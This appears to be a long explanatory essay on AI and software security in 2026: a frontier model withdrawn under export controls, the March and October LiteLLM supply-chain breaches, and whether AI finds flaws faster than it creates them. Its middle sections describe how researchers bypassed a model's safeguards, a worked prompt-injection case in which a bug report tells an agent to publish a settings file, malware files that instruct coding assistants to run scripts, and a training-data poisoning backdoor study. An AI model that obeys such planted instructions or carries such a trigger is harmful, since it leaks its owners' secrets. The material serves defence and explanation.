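The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight it tested could write the same demonstration.

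Each side had an interest in its own version. It made little difference to the customers who was right, since they had no part in the dispute and could not settle it.

Rozenshtein describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thought the government had most likely used a kind of letter that imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation. The rules have not become much clearer since. The government completed a framework for advanced models in August but didn't publish it, and it was still unknown in October which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). Operators of essential services therefore can't easily estimate how likely another withdrawal is.

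#### The available substitutes

For ordinary programming, customers could still use other models, such as Anthropic's previous model (Claude Opus 4.8), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. If so, partners who were using it to protect their software had no equal substitute for at least two weeks.

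Companies could also use open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, the day after the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published another a day later. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised its own new model as free of the risk of export controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents all three as responses to the order. But training a leading model takes longer than a day, so at least for GLM-5.2, only the timing and marketing of the release can have been a response.

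Many users already relied on such models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of the usage of top models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so the figure probably overstates how readily a bank or power company could switch.

#### Temporary and lasting dependence

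The withdrawal was a mild test because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have built anything important on it. The older models also kept working. Losing a model that thousands of companies had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

The effect of an interruption would also depend on what the model was used for. Programs it had written would keep running, but their owners would be slower to change or repair them. An agent that handles customers' requests or manages servers would stop at once. The interruption could be dangerous if a serious vulnerability became public before it ended, because many companies at once would be without their fastest way of writing a patch.

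Companies outside the United States have the most reason to worry, since the order was aimed at foreign nationals. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that even users in allied countries can lose access to a leading model overnight. It describes a European Union plan to develop more of its own AI technology and a British industry project to build a "fully sovereign" model.

Chinese models carry political risk too. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, most of them aimed at parts of the AI industry, and immediately required companies to register exports of these technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of 14 of them and require licences for the other 26. A company that has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever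 the Chinese government decides, but might not get the next version.

### Objections to the premise

Long before AI, programmers shared mistakes by using the same libraries and copying the same examples from websites and textbooks. Models learned many of their bad habits from the resulting code. The evidence doesn't show whether AI has made flaws more alike than this copying already had. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often the same flaw appears across unrelated projects in AI-written and human-written code, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

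AI could even reduce dependence on shared products. Chismon expected companies to replace rented software with programs they build themselves. If a thousand companies rent one sales database, a single break-in at the vendor may expose them all. If each company has AI write its own, more of the databases may be insecure, and they may contain similar flaws. But an attacker would have to break into them one at a time, so they are less likely to fail all at once. The companies would still depend on the same AI provider, so this helps only if their databases can run without it.

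Central control also has an advantage, because one correction to a model can improve the code that all its users get from then on. Wang and colleagues therefore see the models' narrow range of mistakes as an opportunity, since programming languages and tools could be designed to rule those mistakes out. In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic took only about two weeks to train a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But the filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and this affected every user.

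The evidence so far supports this objection only in part. The best coding agents have become more secure, but the average result in Veracode's tests has hardly changed, and models still fail most of its log injection tasks. Providers could have corrected this well-known mistake for all their users, but most apparently haven't. Correcting a model also doesn't fix code already in use, and Liu and colleagues found that developers leave many of the flaws in that code unfixed.

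Using more than one AI model costs money and can weaken security. A company that uses two models has to test both, train its staff on both and secure two sets of connections to its systems. It may also have to accept a worse model for some of the work. That last drawback looks small at the moment, because Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored within about three percentage points of each other in Endor Labs' security ranking.

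Whether diversity is worth the cost depends on its purpose. The correlated errors suggest that a second company's model gives limited protection against shared flaws, so the objection is fairly strong for that purpose. It is weaker for interruptions in supply, because a company with a tested alternative could have continued working on 13 June. But if both suppliers are American, the same government can restrict access to their best models. On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, as the Center for American Progress (2026), a policy institute, recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*. A weaker downloaded model may be a better backup than a second leading model from the same country.

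## AI coding tools as a way in for attackers

Most of the flaws described so far are in software that AI helps to write. The argument's fourth premise concerns the tools themselves, which can let attackers into a company even if the code they write has no flaws.

Some of these openings are ordinary vulnerabilities. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes two critical flaws in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes a company's requests to many AI models and stores the keys for them. One let users with read-only accounts take over the gateway. The other let any user redirect requests to a server of their choice and capture the company's keys. LiteLLM's developers fixed both. An attacker may also be able to give a coding agent orders without finding a flaw in its code.

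### Why attackers want a coding agent

Much of the text a coding agent has to read comes from strangers, including bug reports, web pages and the instructions that come with packages. The agent also runs commands and often has access to credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) for other systems. Human developers have the same access, and attackers targeted them long before AI. But an agent may follow an instruction in a stranger's bug report that a developer would usually ignore.

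Attackers who are already inside a computer can use its AI tools. In 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group found a program called QUIETVAULT that stole developers' tokens and then prompted AI tools on their machines to search for more secrets.

### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection means giving a model instructions through the material it reads. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. In the shop example, the safe query sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats it as a command. Language models receive the developer's request and the stranger's text as one sequence, with no equally reliable way to separate them. The NCSC warned in December 2025 that, for this reason, developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

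A developer might ask an agent to answer new bug reports on a public project. An attacker could then file a report containing instructions for AI assistants to copy the project's settings file into their reply. If the agent follows them and the file contains a password, the password ends up on a public page. The developer has done nothing unusual, and there is no faulty line of code to patch.

AI companies train their models to ignore such orders, which lowers the success rate, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Fixed limits on what the agent can do, which are among the "deterministic" controls Chismon asked for, don't depend on whether the model ignores the order. The leak in the example requires an agent that can read strangers' text, access a secret and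 publish a reply, so removing any one of these abilities prevents it.

The owner of a coding agent can limit the harm from hidden instructions by giving the agent only the access its current task needs and by running it in an isolated environment, such as a temporary virtual computer with no stored passwords. Even with both measures in place, hidden instructions could lead an agent assigned to edit login code to weaken that code, and the harm follows when somebody accepts the change. Many agents ask a person for approval before they run a command, but this helps only if the person reads the request, and developers under time pressure already approve many code changes without comment.

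### Packages that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names in a public registry and upload malicious code under it. The next developer or agent to follow the same recommendation then installs that code.

In a 2025 study, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and found that about a fifth of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. This repetition matters more than the overall rate, because an attacker who registers an invented name benefits only if models also suggest it to other people. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, reported in 2024 that he had uploaded an empty package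 under a name that models kept inventing. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months.

The models in these tests are old, and a current agent can check that a package exists before installing it, but this check doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. A list of approved packages protects a company better, although its developers have to wait for approval whenever they need a new one. Registries can't easily vet every new project. PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, receives 700 to 800 a day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

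### Poisoned training data

Attackers may also be able to influence a model before anyone uses it, by publishing text that its developer later collects for training. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported tests of this kind of attack. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish in response to the phrase, but 100 did not work reliably.

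The largest model in this experiment trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to affect either one. Almost anyone could publish that many web pages. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

But gibberish is fairly harmless and easy to notice. The experiment didn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to write code with a hidden flaw, which is more complicated. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a real attacker would have to get the documents past the developer's filters. The result justifies studying the risk further, but it is weak evidence that attackers can already plant useful backdoors this way. If they could, testers would struggle to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger.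 The NCSC wants buyers to be able to verify where a model came from, but this would not help if an honest developer had trained it on poisoned text.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The best-documented attacks of 2026 used a more familiar route, the software supply chain. LiteLLM was an attractive target because a single installation can hold a company's keys to every AI provider it uses. The cloud security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026). A criminal group known as TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities.

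1. In late February, an attacker stole an access token from Trivy's build system. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, began replacing its credentials, but did not replace them all at once, so the attackers may have seen some of the new ones, as the security company Trend Micro explains.
2. On 19 March, TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to point 76 of the 77 release labels of a Trivy add-on at malicious code.
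3. LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its own build process. The compromised scanner could read the credentials stored there, including those for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.
4. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded a malicious LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after.
5. The packages searched the computers they reached for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers.

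*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), identified three causes: all the build steps shared one environment, the publishing credentials were stored there permanently, and the process did not specify which version of Trivy to use. None of these mistakes involved AI, and any project could have made them.

#### Exposure and downloads

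LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI, which quarantined them, reports 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure is more credible. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions. That makes only 68,000 in 40 minutes, which is fewer than 119,000. In 152 minutes it makes about 258,000, of which 119,000 is 46%. PyPI concluded from this comparison that 40% to 50% of installations simply fetched the newest version.

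The others had mostly "pinned" LiteLLM, meaning they had specified an exact version. The official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, also used pinned packages and was not affected. Pinning blocks new patches as well as new malware, and a developer who updates the pinned version at the wrong moment still gets the malware. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, where a computer refuses packages less than, say, three days old. That would have stopped both malicious versions, but a cooldown works only if somebody else examines the package in the meantime, and urgent security patches need an exception.

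In March, Callum McMahon of the firm FutureSearch discovered malware in the LiteLLM package after it crashed inside Cursor, an AI code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). Willison (2026) recounts that McMahon investigated with Claude, which confirmed the malicious code in an isolated environment and suggested whom to contact at PyPI. AI helped to shorten the attack, although malware that didn't cause a crash might have lasted much longer.

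#### Victims and repair

The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims, because one company's build system may download the same package many times a day. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock linked 153 gigabytes of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that CloudSEK, another security firm, counted more than 2,500 exposed organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, but stressed that this did not prove anyone had broken into them. The number of pipelines is more than three times PyPI's number of downloads, possibly because some pipelines used copies that companies had stored internally, or because the count includes data from other parts of TeamPCP's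 campaign.

That campaign compromised hundreds of programs and breached more than 1,000 companies, according to SC Media's *Google had undercover analyst inside TeamPCP hacking group*. Google used the undercover analyst's information to warn companies and get stolen credentials revoked. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026) mentions that two alleged members of the group were arrested in Australia.

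LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. On 30 March it published a clean version from a new build process with isolated environments. Deleting a malicious package doesn't cancel the keys it has stolen, so each customer also had to find the affected machines and replace every credential on them. An inventory of software components makes this search faster, but it may leave out build tools and developers' laptops. It also can't prevent the theft, since nobody knows which component to look for until someone discovers the attack.

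### The second breach, in October

After March, LiteLLM signed its releases and allowed only one account, tied to an office laptop, to publish them, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But on 21 October, the project's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged.

LiteLLM traced the breach to a leaked key, as The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) explains. It had first suspected that the attacker found its engineers' tokens in log files. On 27 May, a file containing the master key to LiteLLM's experimental platform for AI agents went into a public repository. The team noticed the mistake but never cancelled the key. The platform submitted code changes to GitHub with an unrestricted token belonging to the organisation's owner. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to take this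 token, which gave them control of all LiteLLM's repositories.

The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could publish a release together. The attacker started the release with one token and approved it with the other.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Compromised security scanner | Leaked key to an AI agent platform |
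| How the malware reached PyPI | Direct upload by the attackers | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |

Signing could not stop this attack. A signature shows which pipeline a package came from and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show that the right people controlled the pipeline. The build records for the Docker image named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm", but customers would have noticed only if they had compared the names exactly.

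The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM. Customers also had little time to react. According to Help Net Security, the attacker began testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems, partly to see which AI models the credentials gave access to.

The October breach supports the fourth premise better than the March breach because the attacker got the owner's token from a platform for AI agents. Minimal permissions would have limited the damage, since a platform that submits code changes needs access only to the repositories it works on, not an owner's powers over every repository.

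### Google's findings on UNC6780

In a report of 8 September 2026, Google described TeamPCP, which it calls UNC6780, as a financially motivated group that gets into systems mainly through AI environments and software dependencies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). The group collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. It has also released its malware publicly, so Google expects others to copy its methods.

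Two of these methods weaken the defences described above. The group's malware, Dustmaker, takes temporary tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines and uses them to publish malicious packages. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* reports that these packages have valid signed build records, which can satisfy the automatic trust checks of AI coding agents. After the March attack, PyPI had advised projects to replace permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones. Short-lived tokens still help, because a stolen one soon becomes useless, but they don't protect against malware that uses the token immediately.

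Dustmaker also hides files in project folders, where coding assistants load them automatically. According to Techzine, the files contain instructions for the assistant to run malicious scripts. This technique, used in real attacks, closely resembles prompt injection, but the instructions are in the tool's own configuration and the malware must first reach the project.

Google reported that a suspected North Korean group used a similar method against cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) describes how the hackers changed Claude Code's settings in the victims' repositories so that it downloaded a backdoor. The hackers had already got in by deceiving people, and used Claude Code to spread.

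### What AI adds to an old problem

Attacks on the software supply chain are older than coding agents. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had put a backdoor in updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates. In 2024, an engineer at Microsoft found a backdoor in XZ, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. The backdoor's author had spent more than two years gaining the XZ maintainer's trust. Both backdoors went unnoticed for weeks or months, so a three-day cooldown would not have stopped either.

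AI isn't necessarily the cause of the recent increase in attacks on open-source packages. *Google warns of rise in open source supply chain attacks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google considers these attacks easier than tampering with a vendor's updates because they need less planning and fewer resources.

The strongest argument that AI agents add a new risk is that people are tempted to give them broad access, because agents are more useful the more they can reach. Agents also read far more untrusted text than an ordinary build script does. Any automated tool with an owner's token, though, would have been as dangerous as LiteLLM's agent platform. Broad access is risky even without an attacker, as the interruption at Amazon showed.

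AI has also made some attacks faster. In one case in Google's September report, a criminal who had broken into a company's cloud systems used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions to build a system that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes another case, in which attackers with AI help went from a developer's computer to full control of a cloud environment in less than 72 hours. Attackers would have AI even if no company used coding agents. Adopting these agents creates a separate speed risk, because an agent can install a new package before anyone has looked at it. A cooldown on new packages largely removes that risk.

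It is less clear that AI increases the number of dependencies. If it does, the risk would grow roughly in proportion to the number of packages. For example, if each package had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious in a given year, independently of the others, a program with 200 packages would have about a 2% chance of containing a malicious one, and a program with 400 about 4%. Google thinks faster development has "likely" led people to examine packages less carefully, though this is an expert judgment, not a measurement. AI could also reduce dependencies by writing small functions that developers used to download. Jim Fan, an AI director at Nvidia, recommended lean custom software for this reason after the March attack, The Decoder reports. A company that follows his advice relies less on outside packages but has to check more of its own code.

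AI lets people with little experience build software, and many of them won't know how to pin a package or restrict a token. They depend on their tools' default protections, but users have to turn on a cooldown like the one PyPI recommends. Experienced engineers make security mistakes too, and LiteLLM's left a leaked master key active for more than four months.

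## Whether AI removes flaws faster than it adds them

The main opposing view is that AI removes flaws, including many that people wrote decades ago, faster than it adds them. If so, mass adoption will make software safer on balance, even if the earlier premises about the flaws AI adds and the openings it gives attackers are all true.

### The stock of flaws

The balance can be put as a simple sum:

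flaws next year = flaws now + flaws introduced − flaws removed from running systems

A flaw stays in a running system until someone finds it, a developer publishes a patch, and the system's owner installs the patch. The share of existing flaws removed in a year is therefore roughly the share found × the share of those that developers patch × the share of patches that owners install.

If the number of new flaws and the share of existing flaws removed stay the same every year, the total number of flaws settles at the number of new flaws divided by the share removed. The numbers in this table are invented.

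| Situation | New flaws a year | Found | Patched | Installed | Share removed | Long-run stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10,000 |
| AI doubles the new flaws but finds far more | 4,000 | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% | 11,100 |
| The same, with most patches installed | 4,000 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 68% | 5,800 |
| The same, with few patches installed | 4,000 | 90% | 80% | 25% | 18% | 22,200 |

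In the second row, the stock grows even though AI finds almost every flaw, because half the patches never reach the systems that need them. The last two rows differ only in installation, and one stock is almost four times as large as the other.

A published flaw is more dangerous than one that nobody knows about, so comparing the number of flaws AI adds and removes doesn't fully measure the risk. Attackers can compare the code before and after a patch to work out which flaw it fixed, and then attack systems that haven't been patched. A wave of discoveries can therefore raise the danger for a while, even if it eventually reduces the number of flaws.

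### The surge in discovery

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public but, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

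Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more organisations joined the project in June, some of them in power, water and healthcare.

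It is uncertain how much of this was due to the new model. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On tests that mostly measure how well a model writes exploits (working attacks on known flaws), Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months.

The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations reported serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262% above their 2025 average. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better,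 which saves reviewers' time.

Glasswing accounts for little of the rise in published vulnerabilities (CVEs). KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck attributed only 442 of the 2026 CVEs to Anthropic, but VulnCheck researcher Josh Bressers believes that AI-assisted searching by many people and companies explains most of the increase. Nobody can check this precisely, because a CVE doesn't have to name the tool that found the flaw.

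The rise is even steeper at some large vendors. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. Before June 2026, the average was about 100 a month, according to Dontje's *There's only so much code* (2026).

The security firm Calif used OpenAI models to make two discoveries of flaws in software that much of the economy shares. The first concerned PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* dates the discovery to August, and the PHP project published a fix on 21 October. Some operators, including European government bodies, took their sites offline because they feared being attacked before they could patch, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

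In November, Calif announced a critical flaw in Java, which about 90% of the 500 largest American companies use. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* that Calif's researcher spent about an hour finding the flaw, two hours writing an exploit, and less than $200 on AI use. This was a successful search by an expert, so it doesn't show the average cost of a search. But even if 99 such searches failed for every one that succeeded, the AI use would cost less than $20,000 per flaw, which many criminal groups and any government could afford.

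### From a finding to an installed patch

Few of these findings in open-source software have led to a patch, according to a public dashboard last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
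| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Most of the reported findings (3,225) went to maintainers without outside review, some at the maintainers' request. About 12% of the reported flaws have a known patch. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws around the end of August, so maintainers patched about 208 more over the next ten weeks or so. At that pace, they would need about four years to patch the other 4,458. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic doesn't hear of every patch and maintainers will decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing.

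The programme's figures have attracted criticism. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck later found that Anthropic's public list of findings showed only 202 fixes, while the dashboard showed 421. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3% (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Claude's counts of serious flaws are therefore probably too high, though it is still alarming that half the findings are serious.

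The delay is mostly due to a shortage of people who can check a report and write a safe fix. OpenSSL used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in the past year, 43 led to a CVE, but somebody had to investigate the rest too. Reports have improved since curl's maintainers ended their bug bounty in January. Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) finds that AI reports now usually describe a real bug but often misjudge its severity. Good reports still take time to handle, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

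Companies that fix their own code, and don't need a volunteer to read a report first, have moved much faster. In three weeks, customers used an Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as open-source maintainers have patched on the dashboard.

A published patch then has to reach the systems that need it. IPinfo, a company that collects data about internet addresses, measured how quickly websites installed the October fix for PHP. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* gives these results:

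| Websites | Fixed version after two days | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| On networks where the hosting company updates PHP | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| On cloud servers that their owners update | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| On older PHP versions | Not given | 2.8% |

These are minimum figures, because some systems install a fix without changing the version number they report. This matters most for the older versions, some of which received a fix only as source code and others none at all. IPinfo thinks these hidden fixes can't explain most of the gap between the first two groups. Both groups had the same flaw and the same patch, but in the first group the hosting company was responsible for installing the patch.

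### The race between exploits and patches

The Indian Express reports that AI models can turn a bug into an exploit in hours, a task that used to take an experienced professional weeks or months. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance and former cybersecurity coordinator in Barack Obama's White House, similarly estimates "hours or days" in an interview published by Mint.

Installing patches has not sped up nearly as much. According to Bloomberg Opinion, many organisations usually take 30 to 60 days to patch critical flaws. If a company takes 45 days and attackers need 60 to write an exploit, the company finishes 15 days before they do. If the attackers need only two days, its systems are exposed for 43 days.

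Companies take this long partly because a patch can break a working system. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked bank outages in November to botched patches, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'*. Daniel still advises organisations to install patches as fast as they can, because he considers a broken system a smaller risk than a successful attack.

Keeping up with patching takes a lot of staff. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help with it, on top of 3,000 employees in that area, and the contractors were still there in October, according to ITPro's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. A small water company could not hire on this scale. The bank spent more than $200 million in the third quarter on software repairs and compliance with money-laundering rules combined, according to International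 Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws*, so the cost of the patching alone is unknown. The contractors also learn where the bank's defences are weak, which a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch software vulnerabilities* regards as a new risk.

#### How many flaws attackers use

So far, the number of exploited flaws has grown more slowly than the number discovered. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 45% more CVEs were published in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws were newly found in use by attackers. Cisco's threat research unit, Talos, compared longer periods and found increases of 105% and 37% (Hinton, 2026, in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited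 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, an annual rate about two-thirds higher than in 2025, when it counted 127 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). The three counts use different definitions, but all show more exploited flaws than before.

The evidence on how quickly attackers exploit flaws is mixed. Garrity found in VulnCheck's data that, among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to the first sign of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026, but the number exploited within a month of publication barely changed. Rapid7, another security company, found much shorter delays, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). The two companies probably track different sets of flaws. VulnCheck's includes old flaws that attackers had ignored for years.

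Attackers have exploited some recent flaws very quickly. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed the PHP flaw as exploited five days after the fix. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that in November, attackers began using new flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, within 24 hours of their publication. VulnCheck observed these attacks on decoy systems, so its data don't show how many clinics were attacked.

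Daniel estimates that attackers have historically exploited 5% to 6% of vulnerabilities, and he doesn't expect the share to rise. But even at a constant share, doubling the number of published flaws doubles the number exploited. At 5.5%, 48,150 CVEs would lead to about 2,600 exploited flaws, and 100,000 to about 5,500. VulnCheck's current ratio is only about 1.4%, partly because many attacks come long after publication.

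The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit will fall if AI mostly finds flaws that are hard to use. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, believes it does, and told Reuters that the bugs AI finds tend to be exotic. However, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the AI-discovered vulnerabilities Google studied could let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Both can be true if many of these flaws are serious but difficult to exploit. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI by the middle of the year, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. But AI's clearest recent improvement has been in writing exploits, so bugs that are too difficult for most attackers to exploit today may become easier.

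### Whether the old flaws will run out

Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the existing code. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, predicts a couple of years in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling", but thinks software will end up cleaner. Daniel compares the process to a forest fire that clears out old growth. He expects that within two to three years, developers will be running these tools on software before they release it.

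John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, argues that one big search can't eliminate flaws for good, because software keeps changing and new flaws keep appearing. The backlog in old code can still shrink, since that code is finite, but the number of flaws in the long run depends on how many new ones developers introduce each year. AI review before release could reduce that yearly number, though AI reviewers still miss many flaws.

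In the Lawfare article *AI and Secure Code Generation* (2025), Dave Aitel of OpenAI and Dan Geer, who co-wrote the 2003 monoculture paper, raise the more basic question of whether flaws are sparse or dense. Removing one flaw from a program that has six is a real improvement, but removing one of 6,000 achieves almost nothing, since an attacker can use another.

The answer seems to differ between programs. In curl, which is small and heavily checked, a strong model found almost nothing new. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* (2026) reports that the security company Forescout found far more in ten pieces of networking software used in industrial and medical devices. Forescout's system, built around Claude models, confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them new, but it found only 33 of the 82 known flaws that the researchers used for comparison, or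 about 40%.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many flaws remain, by the method biologists use to count fish in a lake from the share of tagged fish in a second catch. If the system found 40% of the unknown flaws, as it did of the known ones, there were about 164 unknown flaws and about 98 remain. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers based their search rules on earlier investigations, which should have made the system better at finding flaws like the known ones.

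Where flaws are dense, developers gain more by removing whole classes of them or by keeping attackers away from the code that contains them. Aitel and Geer note that the density of flaws may stop mattering if AI tools neutralise whole classes of them, but they put more weight on AI's help in judging which flaws are dangerous. Older tools flag code that resembles past mistakes, whether or not an attacker can reach it. Language models can also consider how the program runs and what an attacker might try. In 2025 Aitel and Geer thought AI could not yet make this judgment, but models that write working exploits have since made part of that view outdated.

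AI has already helped keep attackers away from code that may contain flaws. Claude found that OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, let people reach the code for a switched-off feature before they had logged in. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that the developers then made about 20% of the code unreachable without logging in. Outsiders who can't log in can therefore no longer exploit any flaws in that code, including those nobody has found.

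### Maintained and abandoned systems

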